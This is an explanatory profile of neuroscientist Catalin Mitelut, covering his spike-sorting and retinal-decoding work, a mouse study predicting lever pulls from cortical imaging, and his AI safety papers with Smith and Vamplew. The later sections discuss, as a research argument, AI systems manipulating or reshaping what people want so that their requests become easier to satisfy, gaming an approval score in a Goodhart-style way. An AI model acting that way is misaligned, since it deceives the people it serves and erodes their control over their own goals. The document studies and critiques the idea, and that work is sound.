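# Catalin Mitelut: from neuroscience to AI safety and brain emulation

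## Training and research posts in neuroscience

Catalin Mitelut is a neuroscientist who works on self-initiated action, meaning movements that an animal or person starts without an external cue for when to move. In 2022 Mitelut published a study of activity in the mouse cortex during the seconds before a mouse pulls a lever. Mitelut has also written about AI safety since 2022, and two papers with Ben Smith and Peter Vamplew discuss how AI systems can take away people's control over their future. Mitelut also founded Netholabs, a company that records animal brains in order to model them.

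In his papers with Smith and Vamplew, Mitelut criticizes intent alignment, a common goal in AI safety. An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its users or operators intend, even if it misunderstands their request. Mitelut argues that an intent-aligned system could still leave its users with less control over their lives later on.

### Law, the Allen Institute and the doctorate

Mitelut's earliest qualification is probably a law degree. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on emerging technologies, puts "JD, PhD" after Mitelut's name in a short profile titled *Catalin Mitelut*. A JD is the standard law degree in the United States. The profile doesn't include the law school or the year.

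PL Network's *Catalin Mitelut*, an entry in an online directory of technology teams, also lists a period at the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, again without dates or a job title. It may have overlapped with the doctorate. JoVE's *Catalin Mitelut*, an author page at a scientific video journal, lists a July 2016 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on inferring cortical function in the mouse visual system from large-scale recordings. The Allen Institute was doing this kind of work at the time, so the paper is the most likely product of Mitelut's time there.

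Mitelut's PhD is much better documented. It is from the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver, which issued the thesis in 2017 and dates the graduation to February 2018. The thesis is in systems neuroscience, the study of how large groups of neurons, in one brain area or across many, produce perception, memory and movement. Researchers in this field often work with two kinds of signal. Fine electrodes pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons communicate. Widefield calcium imaging covers far more tissue in less detail, using a camera to film a large part of the cortex at once through fluorescence that rises and falls with neural activity.

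In the thesis *Characterizing single neuron activity patterns and dynamics using multi-scale spontaneous neuronal activity*, Mitelut looked for structure in the brain's spontaneous activity. Mitelut began by criticizing twentieth-century experimenters for mostly treating the brain as a reflex system, presenting a stimulus and recording the response. The brains of all mammals are active even without a stimulus, and Mitelut held that incoming signals modulate this activity more than they drive it.

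Some of Mitelut's work tested spike-sorting software. An electrode in the cortex picks up spikes from several neurons at once, and the software assigns each spike to a neuron, largely by the shape of its waveform. The software is hard to check because the correct assignments are unknown for most real recordings. Mitelut built detailed biophysical simulations in which they were known and ran existing sorting programs on them. Error rates were low, and the operator's skill mattered as much as the choice of program.

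The thesis also related the firing of single neurons to activity across the whole surface of the mouse cortex. For each neuron, Mitelut averaged the widefield images of cortical activity taken around the time of each spike. The resulting map showed which areas tended to be active when the neuron fired. Neurons in the cortex fired together with the matching area in the opposite hemisphere and with areas one synapse away. Neurons in the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, fired together with a more varied set of areas. Mitelut was third author of *Mapping cortical mesoscopic networks of single spiking cortical or sub-cortical neurons* (Xiao, Vanni and colleagues, 2017), which presented this method using both anaesthetised and awake mice.

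A last set of recordings, from cat visual cortex and mouse sensory cortex, concerned UP-states, periods when many cortical neurons switch together from near silence to activity. Mitelut found that these switches fell into a few recurring types and that neurons in the cat's visual cortex became active in a partly fixed order. For many neurons, the order drifted over periods longer than half an hour, so a model fitted to brain activity on one day may not work on another.

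Mitelut's thesis supervisor was probably Nicholas Swindale, a vision scientist at UBC. The thesis record lists no supervisor, but UBC lists the dissertation on a faculty member's page with others on cat visual cortex and the development of visual maps. Those subjects fit the former students listed on the page *Nicholas V. Swindale* in Neurotree, an academic family tree. Neurotree does not list Mitelut as a student, but it includes a 2019 paper led by Mitelut among Swindale's publications. The two continued to publish together. In *Spontaneous activity in cortical neurons is stereotyped and non-Poisson*, Swindale, Spacek and colleagues (2023) used recordings from monkeys, cats and mice to test the usual mathematical model of spontaneous firing, in which each spike occurs at random and independently of the last. The firing departed from that model in stereotyped ways.

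### Columbia and the retinal decoder

According to PL Network, Mitelut next held a postdoctoral post at Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute, a brain research centre in New York. The evidence for its date is a 2021 paper that gives Columbia as Mitelut's affiliation. Mitelut probably worked in the group of Liam Paninski, the paper's senior Columbia author, who develops statistical methods for neural data.

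The paper is about decoding, or predicting a behaviour or stimulus from recorded neural activity with a statistical model. Researchers fit the model on part of the data and test it on the rest. If it predicts the unseen part better than chance, the recorded activity contains information about the behaviour or stimulus. This does not show that the brain uses that information, or that the activity caused the behaviour.

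*Nonlinear Decoding of Natural Images From Large-Scale Primate Retinal Ganglion Recordings* (Kim, Brackbill and colleagues, 2021) reports an attempt to reconstruct photographs from the signals that leave the eye. Mitelut was the fifth of eight authors. The recordings came from an earlier project, described in *Reconstruction of natural images from responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* (Brackbill and colleagues, 2020). Experimenters took retinas from terminally anaesthetised macaques used by other researchers, and laid patches about 3 mm across on a grid of 512 electrodes. They showed each patch 10,000 natural images while recording from the retinal ganglion cells, the neurons whose fibres form the optic nerve. Spike sorting, the topic of Mitelut's simulations at UBC, separated the signals into 2,094 units in one data set and 1,897 in a second. Some units were fragments of a cell or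 several cells merged, but the team kept them because they still carried usable information.

The decoder splits each picture into a blurred version, which holds the broad shapes and shading, and the fine detail left over when the blurred version is subtracted. A linear method recovers the blurred part. It counts each unit's spikes in two windows, 30 to 170 and 170 to 300 milliseconds, which catch the responses to the image appearing and disappearing. Call the table of counts *X*, with one row per image, and the table of pixel values *Y*. The method, ridge regression, looks for weights *β* such that *Xβ* comes close to *Y*, and has an exact solution:

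$$\hat{\beta} = (X^{T}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{T}Y$$

The constant *λ* penalises large weights, which keeps the decoder from fitting noise. Kim and colleagues set it at 4,833 by trying values on the training images.

A neural network reconstructs the fine detail. For each pixel, it uses only the 25 most informative units, which adds up to 805 different units across the whole image. It receives their spikes in 10-millisecond steps, so it can use timing that the linear method discards. The program adds the network's output to the linear method's, and a second network, trained to turn blurry reconstructions into the original photographs, sharpens the sum. This last stage draws on what natural images generally look like as well as on the spikes.

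The team trained on 9,900 images and tested on the remaining 100. The score is the correlation between reconstructed and original pixel values, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Decoder | Correlation with the original image |
|---|---|
| Linear, blurred part only | 0.887 |
| Linear, whole image | 0.890 |
| Neural network, whole image | 0.874 |
| Linear for the blurred part, network for the detail | 0.901 |
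| Linear for the whole image, then sharpening | 0.903 |
| All three stages | 0.912 |

The full system scored highest, but by a small margin. Most of the score comes from broad shapes, which the linear method already recovers almost perfectly (0.975 against the blurred originals). With the sharpening stage in place, the network for detail adds only 0.009. Its contribution is clearer on the detail alone, where it scored 0.360 against 0.282 for the linear method. The abstract's claim that fine features "can only be decoded using nonlinear techniques" is too strong, since the linear method recovered some of them. Even the network missed most of the detail, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and how much of the detail the spikes contain is unknown.

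The team also tested where the network's advantage came from. Using 150 further images, each shown ten times, they swapped pieces of a cell's response between repeats of the same image. Scrambling the timing within each cell's response raised the network's error on fine detail by 1.9% and left the linear method's essentially unchanged. Scrambling the coordination between cells made no significant difference to either. So the network gained a little from the timing of individual cells' responses. These retinas responded unusually consistently to repeats of the same image, and the team warn that the results might differ in noisier conditions such as dim light.

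A computer-science bibliography of Mitelut's papers lists a second item from 2021, a conference paper on using recurrent neural networks to work out how different brain regions affect the classification of behaviour. Like the mouse study, it is about decoding what an animal does.

### Basel and New York University

The next two posts are harder to put in order. An undated Foresight Institute page, which lists talks from 2024, describes Mitelut as a postdoctoral researcher at both New York University (NYU) and the University of Basel. PL Network mentions NYU but not Basel. The mouse study, *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice several seconds prior* (Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), lists Basel's Biozentrum, a centre for molecular life sciences, among its affiliations. Mitelut's connection to Basel therefore seems to go back at least to 2022.

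The Basel laboratory was probably Flavio Donato's. A 2026 conference listing for *Developmental dynamics shape the ontogeny of hippocampus-dependent memories*, a poster from Basel, also shows a poster by Nathalie Immerzeel, Mitelut, Donato and others on how a learned association shapes activity in the hippocampus when an animal maps a new place. That topic fits the laboratory's research on how the brain circuits for navigation and memory mature, described in University of Basel's *Neurobiology (Donato)*. The shared poster is evidence that Mitelut and Donato collaborated, but Mitelut's employment in the laboratory is a guess based on it.

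At NYU, Mitelut worked with Dan Sanes on Mongolian gerbils and was first author on *Continuous monitoring and machine vision reveals that developing gerbils exhibit structured social behaviors* (Mitelut, Diez Castro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers filmed three gerbil families, with 12 pups and 6 adults in total, around the clock for two weeks, starting when the pups first left the nest at about 15 days old. This produced more than 1,000 hours of video. They shaved a different pattern into each animal's fur so that tracking software could tell the animals apart. The software identified adults correctly 97% of the time and pups 91% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

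Mitelut and colleagues studied how animals come to fend for themselves. They define agency as "the capacity to self-organize one's actions towards goals", a biological notion that requires much less than the one in the papers about AI. By day 19, pups spent as much time near one another as adults did. Visits to the food hopper rose fastest between days 22 and 26, and visits to the waterspout between days 24 and 26. The team interpret this as support for a model in which early social contact helps pups explore alone later. The order of events is consistent with that model, but they did not raise pups without siblings to see whether independence came later. Suckling pups also have little need for a waterspout. The reported preference for siblings over parents depends on the measure. On day 16, pups approached adults about ten times a day and other pups fewer than four times, though they spent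 longer near the other pups.

Mitelut also worked on *Unsupervised discovery of family specific vocal usage in the Mongolian gerbil*, a study that used software to sort calls into clusters without human labels. Each family favoured its own set of calls, and these preferences lasted for weeks. They may be a dialect that marks kinship.

### The readiness potential and free will

Gerbils learning to forage and mice pulling levers both act without a cue telling them when, and neuroscientists have argued for sixty years over what happens in the brain just before such an act. In 1964 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke reported that a slow change in electrical activity, recorded at the scalp, precedes voluntary movement. This change, called the readiness potential, typically begins 0.5 to 1.5 seconds before a person flexes a finger or wrist, over areas at the top of the brain involved in planning movement.

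Benjamin Libet turned the readiness potential into a problem about free will. In experiments published in 1983, he and his colleagues asked people to move whenever they felt like it and to report, from a fast-moving clock, when they had first felt the urge. The readiness potential started before the reported urge. If the brain is already preparing the movement when the person becomes aware of wanting to move, the conscious decision appears to be a late awareness of a process already under way. Later brain-scanning studies found a longer interval. In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used brain activity from several seconds before a button press to predict which of two buttons a person would press.

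How much this proves depends partly on the size of the effect. In Soon's study, the early predictions were only a few percentage points more accurate than a coin toss, and predictions at the moment of movement were about ten points more accurate. A slight early bias towards one button is compatible with the person deciding later. The argument also depends on the premise that a choice is free only if it begins in awareness, which many philosophers reject.

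Aaron Schurger and colleagues raised a different challenge in 2012, about the readiness potential itself. They proposed that brain activity drifts up and down at random, and that when nothing else determines when to move, a person moves when the drift happens to cross a threshold. Averaging many recordings aligned to the moment of movement would then show a smooth rise, because the alignment selects moments when activity had just risen. On this account the rise is real but is not a sign of a decision made seconds earlier. The dispute is therefore about whether activity before a movement has structure that random drift would not produce. Mitelut's thesis had asked much the same question about spontaneous activity in general.

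Human volunteers are poor subjects for settling this question. Scalp electrodes and scanners blur brain activity over space or time, and few people will sit through thousands of trials. Volunteers told to act freely are still following an instruction, and people asked to choose at random tend not to. Mice will pull a lever for water hundreds of times over months while a camera films their cortex.

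## The 2022 study of self-initiated action in mice

Mitelut ran this experiment with Timothy Murphy of UBC and others, and published it in *eLife* in November 2022. They wanted to know whether brain activity before a self-initiated action has structure that random activity lacks. They did not address Libet's question about when the conscious urge to act arises, since mice can't report such an urge.

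### The lever task and the imaging

The experiment used six male mice. The researchers restricted each animal's water, held its head still and put a lever within reach of its right paw. To earn a drop of water, the mouse had to pull the lever past a set angle and hold it for at least a tenth of a second without pulling it all the way. No light or sound signaled when to pull. Pulls in the three seconds after a reward earned nothing. Each mouse completed 42 to 109 sessions of about 22 minutes and made 1,454 to 6,999 rewarded pulls in total.

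Four of the six mice often pulled again about three seconds after their previous pull, which suggests that they had learned the waiting rule. But they did not follow it consistently. One mouse typically made 135 unrewarded pulls and 42 rewarded ones in a session.

The mice carried a gene for GCaMP6, a protein that glows green under blue light when calcium rises inside an active neuron. A camera filmed the top of the cortex 30 times a second through a window implanted over the skull. Each pixel covered 68 micrometres and so mixed the signals of many neurons. Changes in blood flow also affect the brightness of such images, and the team couldn't subtract this effect because they used only one colour of light. They expected it to be small because earlier recordings from mice with a protein that doesn't respond to calcium had shown little of it.

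### Finding the earliest prediction

The researchers cut out the 30 seconds of film centred on each rewarded pull. For comparison, they also cut out 30-second pieces centred on random moments at least three seconds away from a pull. They compressed the film with principal component analysis, which replaces thousands of pixels with a few patterns that account for most of the variation. With ten patterns, one second of film (30 frames) becomes 300 numbers.

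The team trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to distinguish one-second windows before a pull from windows around random moments. They used nine-tenths of the trials for training and the rest for testing, repeating this ten times so that each trial was tested once. Guessing would be right half the time. They trained a separate classifier for each position of the window, moving it one frame at a time. They labelled each result with the time the window ended, so a prediction made three seconds before the pull used no film from the final three seconds.

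At each position, a statistical test compared the ten accuracy scores with 50%, with a correction for the large number of tests. The team started at the pull and went back in time for as long as the scores stayed significantly above chance, and the point where this run ended was the earliest decoding time. A high score ten seconds before the pull didn't count if the scores in between were no better than chance.

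Mice tend to pull in bursts, so the classifier may appear to predict a pull when it is actually detecting one the mouse made, say, eight seconds earlier. At first the team excluded only pulls that followed another within three seconds. In the summary posted with their public data in February 2022, Mitelut and colleagues reported predictions from one second to more than ten seconds ahead. After the reviewers objected, the team repeated the analysis using only pulls that followed at least 15 seconds without any pull, rewarded or not. Few pulls qualified (503 in one mouse), so they combined trials from different days into groups of 50 to 200.

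The table gives the average earliest decoding time for each mouse, in seconds before the pull.

| Mouse | Single sessions | Sessions combined | No pull in previous 15 s | No pull in previous 15 s, smoothed signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| M2 | 2.9 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| M3 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| M4 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 4.3 or 5.0 |
| M5 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| M6 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 2.5 | 3.7 |

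The paper gives two different figures for M4 in the last column. Excluding recent pulls cut the earliest decoding time to about two seconds on average. Some of this reduction came from having fewer trials, spread over more days. When the team randomly discarded trials from the original data until the trial counts matched, most decoding times shortened too.

The paper's main claim, that pulls are predictable about three to seven seconds ahead, depends on a signal smoothed to remove fluctuations faster than 0.3 cycles per second. The team's filter used only past data, which delayed the signal, so they shifted the result 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds, earlier to compensate. This shift lets each window include information from up to 3.3 seconds after its label. In five of the six mice, smoothing lengthened the decoding time by less than 3.3 seconds, so the gain may come partly or wholly from film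 recorded closer to the pull. The reviewers did not raise this problem. The unsmoothed figures, 1.6 to 3.1 seconds, are safer.

Predictions that beat chance can still be unreliable. In two examples that the team chose for their long decoding times, accuracy exceeded 80% at the moment of the pull but was much lower several seconds before. The test also had the classifier distinguish pulls from random moments, while in a real session most moments don't lead to a pull. M6 typically made 45 rewarded pulls in a session of 1,330 seconds, so the chance that one would come five seconds after a given moment was about 3.4%. If a classifier were right 60% of the time whether or not a pull was coming, its predictions of a pull would be correct only about 5% of the time.

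### Activity before a pull

On average, activity in the motor cortex began to fall about five seconds before a pull and rose again shortly before the movement. The fall also appeared when the team excluded pulls that followed another too closely. Variation between trials decreased in five mice and increased in one, usually starting about three seconds before the pull or earlier. The team could not check this result with the 15-second rule, because combining trials from different days added too much variation.

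Pulls also tended to come at particular points in slow waves of cortical activity. The researchers fitted a sine wave to the last five seconds before each pull and noted the point in its cycle when the mouse pulled. In many sessions, most pulls fell within a quarter of the cycle, while random moments were spread almost evenly around it. Some mice started more than half their pulls near the crest, compared with about 30% of movements in an earlier human study. Other mice preferred the rising part of the wave. One reviewer pointed out that activity may simply fall when a mouse stops moving and rise when it starts again, without any continuing wave.

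Predictions were better with the whole visible cortex than with any single area. The area that receives touch signals from the limbs was generally the most informative, followed by the motor cortex, and the visual cortex was the least informative. This comparison used all rewarded pulls, including those soon after another pull. The advantage of using the whole visible cortex suggests that the useful information is spread across areas, though adding data often improves a classifier regardless.

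An earlier conference paper, *Uncovering the effect of different brain regions on behavioral classification* (Zhang, Mitelut and colleagues, 2021), had studied the contribution of different areas with a different classifier, recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry information from each step to the next. On simulated data and on recordings of mice performing a self-initiated action, these networks did as well as support vector machines or better. The follow-up, *Behavioral Classification of Sequential Neural Activity Using Time Varying Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), let the network's weights change during a sequence so that it could classify behaviour earlier. In data from mice and humans, areas involved in touch and in preparing movement contributed heavily to the classification.

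The activity before a pull also changed over weeks in some mice. Earliest decoding times became significantly shorter in mice M1 and M6, and a third mouse showed a similar trend. Mitelut and colleagues suggest that control of a practised movement may pass to structures below the cortex, which the camera could not image. They also mention that the implants may have slowly degraded.

### Could random fluctuations produce the same pattern?

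The main rival explanation is Schurger's accumulator model. Let *x* stand for the level of activity that drives a movement:

$$dx = (I - kx)\,dt + c\,dW$$

Here *I* is a steady push towards moving, *k* is a leak that pulls activity back down, and *c* sets the size of the random steps *dW*. Activity wanders around the level *I/k*, and the animal moves when it happens to reach a threshold *θ*. If a researcher lines up many movements and looks back *s* seconds, the average activity is roughly

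$$\bar{x}(-s) \approx \frac{I}{k} + \left(\theta - \frac{I}{k}\right)e^{-ks}$$

This is the smooth rise that Schurger described. With a leak of 0.5 per second, for example, average activity is 8% of the way to the threshold five seconds before the movement and 37% two seconds before. According to *Probing for intentions*, a 2025 study of people, the model accounts for both the shape of the readiness potential and the times people wait before moving. In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (2018), Schurger also explored a version with more realistic noise, in which each fluctuation depends on earlier ones. These slower fluctuations could make the rise begin earlier.

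This model predicts several of the mouse results. Activity just before a movement differs from activity at random moments, so a classifier that compares the two should beat chance. The variation between trials should also shrink as the movement approaches, because every trial ends at the same threshold. Neither result shows that the mouse began preparing seconds in advance.

The fall in activity is harder to explain with the model. In the simplest version, a single signal drifts up to a threshold, and its average rises without dipping first. The researchers searched their videos for left-paw movements unrelated to the lever, with no pull in the 15 seconds before or five seconds after, and no other tracked movement in the five seconds before. They found between 96 and 557 per mouse. Average activity in the motor cortex did rise this way before these movements, starting about two seconds ahead,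 much as the readiness potential does in people. Before lever pulls, it fell first. So something besides a simple drift to a threshold seems to happen before a pull, though it could be the mouse holding still.

The classifier could not predict the isolated paw movements better than chance. These movements are the study's closest match to a person flexing a finger for no particular reason, the kind of action at the centre of the free-will debate. Mitelut and colleagues suggest that activity before these movements varies more, but they could not rule out the small number of trials as the cause. The preprint listed with the public data has a more careful title than the published paper, limiting the prediction to "goal-directed, but not random actions".

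Mitelut and colleagues also count the changes over weeks as evidence against a purely random origin. They cite a 2021 human study in which the readiness potential grew with learning. But practice could also change the push or the threshold in Schurger's model while the exact moment of action remained random. The team did not fit the model to their recordings, which would have been a more direct test.

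### The reviewers' objections

One reviewer doubted that the findings were specific to voluntary action. In the first draft, Mitelut and colleagues defined volition as a sense of control over one's actions, which nobody can measure in a mouse. The reviewer argued that if "voluntary" meant only "without a cue", self-initiated movements should be compared with the same movements made in response to a cue. A comparison with random moments could not separate signals specific to self-initiated movement from those that came before any pull.

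In their published response, Mitelut and colleagues agreed that they had not defined "voluntary" well enough, and replaced it with "self-initiated" when describing the mice. They did not add a cued condition, leaving that to future studies. They argued that mice usually move as soon as a cue comes, so there would be no timing to predict seconds ahead. They wrote that a trained mouse might show a similar fall in activity while waiting for a cue, but that its action would then depend on the cue and so would not be self-initiated. This justifies the label but doesn't resolve the reviewer's objection, because if the same fall also appears while a mouse waits for a cue, it isn't specific to self-initiated action.

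*Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) had already made this kind of comparison in people. Participants waited for a target on a screen and either chose when to skip ahead or skipped only when told to. The electrical signal became more consistent from trial to trial before the skips they chose themselves. An accumulator model could reproduce this if its noise also decreased before the action, so even a difference between cued and uncued movements may not settle the argument about randomness.

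Another reviewer thought the classifier was detecting a pause. The mice had to wait three seconds between rewards, and their movements became less frequent about three to five seconds before a pull. Perhaps they had learned to keep still and then pull, and the early signal marked the start of the pause. In reply, the team showed that in 59% to 90% of rewarded pulls, depending on the mouse, the animal moved for at least one of the preceding five seconds. When the team sorted the trials by how much the mice had moved, the stillest trials did not show a clearly deeper fall in activity, but the averages were noisy, and only about half the trials had video.

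I find the pause explanation plausible.

Mitelut and colleagues concede that their data cannot rule out that the mice were "counting" before each pull. A learned habit of pausing could persist even in trials with 15 seconds since the last pull, when the three-second rule was no longer in force. However, they point out that mouse M1's pulls were still predictable, even though it never seemed to learn the wait.

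Another objection was about small movements of the face and body, which are known to affect activity across much of the mouse cortex. The videos, at 15 frames a second, could not capture these movements well enough for the team to remove their effect. The reviewer thought that removing it might reduce the earliest decoding time to a fraction of a second. The team found no regular sequence of paw or tongue movements before pulls, but this is little evidence about whisker movements or changes in posture.

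The researchers write that their results support "a causal role" for the early activity. That claim goes further than the experiment allows, because they recorded the cortex without altering it. To test causation, they would have needed to change the activity seconds before a pull and see whether the pull came sooner, later or not at all. They suggest such an experiment, using light to switch the motor cortex on or off.

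### Later experiments

The closest later result is in *A brain-wide, trial- and time-dependent deterministic drive for self-initiated action decisions*, a 2025 preprint. The researchers recorded single neurons in eight brain areas while mice started actions without a cue. Activity in all eight areas predicted when the mice would act, up to several seconds ahead. The researchers attribute this to a drive that starts at a different level and grows at a different rate on each trial, and that speeds up as the action approaches. In their account, noise affects the timing, but the drive can trigger the action without it. The result supports Mitelut's view that the early activity has structure, and it addresses Schurger's model more directly than the lever study did. It doesn't show that the fall in cortical activity before a lever pull is part of the same process.

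Neuroscience News' *Brain Signals for Self-Timed Actions Revealed* describes evidence on cues from a different part of the mouse brain, a pathway that carries dopamine signals to the cortex. Activity in this pathway increased just before self-initiated actions but not in response to cues. Some signals therefore distinguish the two kinds of action, but this one appears shortly before the movement, so it isn't evidence about activity several seconds earlier.

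A 2026 conference abstract, *Temporal Dynamics of Self-Initiated Voluntary Actions in Mice*, reports that the timing of mice's actions varied with their motivation and with earlier events in the task. The researchers have begun fitting accumulator models to this behaviour, and preliminary results suggest that what a mouse has learned about rewards can change both the rate of accumulation and the threshold.

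## The argument about human agency with Ben Smith and Peter Vamplew

In September 2022, two months before the mouse study came out, Mitelut asked whether people still have agency if another person or an algorithm can predict what they will do next. The question appeared in *Agency engineering*, a post under the username "catubc" on LessWrong, an online forum with many posts on AI safety. The post refers to Thomas Aquinas, who asked nearly 800 years ago whether people can be free if God knows everything they will do. Mitelut reads Aquinas as answering yes, mostly because God had no interest in interfering. Mitelut worried about powerful systems that can predict people and whose owners do want to interfere.

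One commenter replied that prediction alone does not take away people's freedom. If the world is regular enough for perfect prediction, people were never free in that sense, whether or not anyone predicts them. This is a fair correction, since a waiter who knows a regular customer's order has no power over the customer. But prediction does make interference easier, because a system that knows how a person will react to each of a thousand messages can send the one that works.

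### The forum posts

Most of the post is about where intentions come from. Mitelut thinks people use conscious reasoning mostly to work out how to reach goals that culture, status and other people have already supplied, even though they feel that they choose those goals themselves. For example, progressives will probably back a conservative policy if they hear that their side voted for it, and conservatives will probably do the same with a progressive one. That is reasonable evidence that people take opinions on policy from their group. Mitelut also concludes that group loyalty can overwrite a person's core identity, which is a much bigger claim, since many people have no deep convictions about most policies.

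If society shapes intent, AI can shape it too. Mitelut expected people to misuse AI to manipulate others, and misaligned AI to manipulate people too. The more controversial claim was that AI aligned with human intent would also change that intent, "as a feature—not as a failure mode". For instance, an AI asked to cure cancer might lead people to accept solutions such as constant monitoring or stopping some people from having children. Afterwards, it would be hard to tell whether people had accepted the plan because it was good or because the AI had changed their values.

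Several readers answered that a truly aligned AI would not change human intent. One thought Mitelut was describing AI that only seems aligned, and that a truly aligned AI would protect people from such influence. Mitelut replied that intent depends on society, and that widespread AI will change society whatever the AI's goals are.

This reply works for side effects. Cars changed what people wanted from life without anyone designing them to, and a widely used AI would do the same. The reply is weaker for deliberate manipulation, which an AI could avoid if it understood what manipulation is and gave enough weight to avoiding it. Some harder cases fall between the two, such as honest advice that predictably changes someone's mind. Neither Mitelut's post nor the label "truly aligned" settles which of these influences are acceptable.

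Mitelut suggested deciding what people value and hard-coding it as a set of rights. A commenter was pessimistic about hard-coding complicated rules, and Mitelut agreed that it was probably not the best solution. In later posts, up to March 2023, Mitelut looked for flaws in some central concepts of AI safety and argued that people may not simply maximise utility, because much of life consists of enjoying things that bring no obvious reward.

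### Smith, Vamplew and the 2023 preprint

Mitelut worked in academic neuroscience throughout this period, with AI safety as a sideline. The May 2023 preprint lists Mitelut's affiliations as New York University and the Zurich AI Alignment Group, a local AI safety group. The work was therefore independent of any AI company or AI safety laboratory, though Mitelut had a university post.

Peter Vamplew, of Federation University Australia, works on multi-objective reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it, usually with a single number. A multi-objective system keeps a separate score for each objective, such as a delivery robot's speed and safety, so that a low safety score stays visible even when the speed score is high. Vamplew had argued since at least 2018 that aligning AI with people requires several objectives.

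Ben Smith, of the University of Oregon, was interested in the same approach. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert wrote an essay on it for the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site. They thanked Vamplew for reviewing the essay, so he and Smith were in contact before the preprint. They also thanked the organisers of AI Safety Camp, a programme for people starting research in the field. Mitelut may have met Smith and Vamplew through the same forums.

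Mitelut summarised the preprint in a forum post with the same title, *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. Human agency here means the future availability of goals that a person can achieve and that serve their well-being. The definition draws on the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Philip Pettit. It requires that nobody dominates the person and that they have the means to reach the goals.

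Agency is different from the sense of agency, which is the feeling of controlling one's own actions and their effects. Mitelut argues that evolution gave people this feeling as a rough guide to real control. It worked well enough when the main influences on a person were other people and the natural world. An AI that understands people far better than they understand themselves could reduce their real control while leaving the feeling intact, so they would have no reason to complain.

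Experiments on "choice blindness" give this some support. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then sometimes handed them the other photograph by sleight of hand. People missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. They may notice more often when the choice matters more to them, such as one about their job or their children.

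The preprint also uses neuroscience to argue that human choices are becoming predictable. From the 1950s to the 2010s, the number of neurons researchers could record at once doubled every 7.4 years. By 2021 a team had recorded a million neurons in a mouse, sampling each about twice a second. Mitelut thinks that recording 1% of the neurons in the human cortex, or far fewer, could bring major breakthroughs in decoding human action, perhaps within years.

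The weak early predictions in the mouse study and in Soon's experiment don't justify this much confidence. Recording more neurons may help, but it is unknown how much of a later choice is present in earlier brain activity. The argument about AI doesn't depend on brain recordings, since a system that recommends videos can learn from people's clicks what keeps them watching.

### Why an AI might simplify what people want

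The three published a revised version in 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. *Position* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2024) bases the argument on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A system scored on how well the outcome matches what people want can raise its score by improving the outcome or by changing what people want to something easier to provide. As problems get harder, the second option becomes easier relative to the first. They conclude that intent-aligned systems will converge on removing human control "by design rather than by accident".

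Much depends on whose intent the system is scored against, and when that intent is measured. A system scored against what people want at the end can raise its score by changing what they want. Scoring it against what they wanted at the start removes that incentive, though the change could still happen as a side effect. The preprint quotes a definition from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, under which an aligned agent takes no actions "that we would judge to be bad/problematic/dangerous/catastrophic". An AI that first altered people's judgement could meet this definition if their later judgement counts.

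Rewarding a system for satisfying intent is also different from building one that tries to do what people intend. Most people don't intend an AI to make them easier to please, so a system that did this on purpose would not be intent-aligned in the usual sense. The Goodhart argument is strongest as a warning about training, because developers who reward approval may get a system that pursues approval, even if they wanted one that follows intent.

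Mitelut discussed this with a commenter in July 2024, the day after speaking about the work at ICML. The commenter thought that any working form of intent alignment must stop the AI from deliberately changing its user's intent, and that an AI which understood the concept could manage this by doing what the user meant and checking when unsure. Mitelut answered that even an aligned AI, under enough pressure to solve a problem that is too hard, will eventually find that it can change the person's intent instead. But this answer assumes that the AI would change the request rather than report that it can't fulfil it. Developers could reward it for admitting failure, although that gets harder if customers prefer systems that always deliver a result.

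Mitelut also entered the forum summary in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, as an argument that humanity is likely to suffer an existential catastrophe if it develops artificial general intelligence. The summary describes people losing political, economic and social power even though no AI seeks power for itself. That is possible, but it requires many more steps than a change in individual preferences. People would have to lose control of their governments and economies, and fail to recover it, while their AI systems were still trying to help them.

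### A formula for preserving agency

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew propose agency preservation, meaning that an AI should evaluate its effects on human agency separately from how well it meets human intent. Let $f_t(g_i)$ stand for how much goal $g_i$ contributes to a person's agency at time $t$. The preprint's equations 3 and 4 add up these contributions after an action, with a weight $\zeta$ on any goal whose value has fallen. In compact notation:

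$$F_{t+1}=\sum_i U_i,\qquad U_i=\begin{cases} f_{t+1}(g_i) & \text{if } f_{t+1}(g_i)\ge f_t(g_i)\\ \zeta\, f_{t+1}(g_i) & \text{if } f_{t+1}(g_i)<f_t(g_i)\end{cases}$$

Mitelut writes that the weight can take any value, including one that allows no loss of options or freedoms, but the formula as printed cannot rule out all such loss.

In an invented example that is not in the preprint, a person has two goals worth 5 each, so total agency is 10. One action changes the values to 12 and 1, which gives a total of $12+\zeta$. This is lower than the total for doing nothing only if $\zeta$ is below −2. With $\zeta=-5$, the total is 7 and the AI rejects the action. Another action changes the values to 12 and 0, which gives a total of $12+\zeta\times 0=12$, whatever $\zeta$ is. The AI accepts this action even though it destroys the second goal. With any negative weight, eliminating a goal scores higher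 than leaving a little of it.

This is easy to repair by penalising the size of the fall instead of weighting what remains:

$$F_{t+1}=\sum_i f_{t+1}(g_i)-\kappa\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; f_t(g_i)-f_{t+1}(g_i)\bigr)$$

With $\kappa=1$, the two actions score 9 and 7. Both are worse than doing nothing, and destroying the goal is worse than reducing it, so the mistake in the formula doesn't invalidate the proposal.

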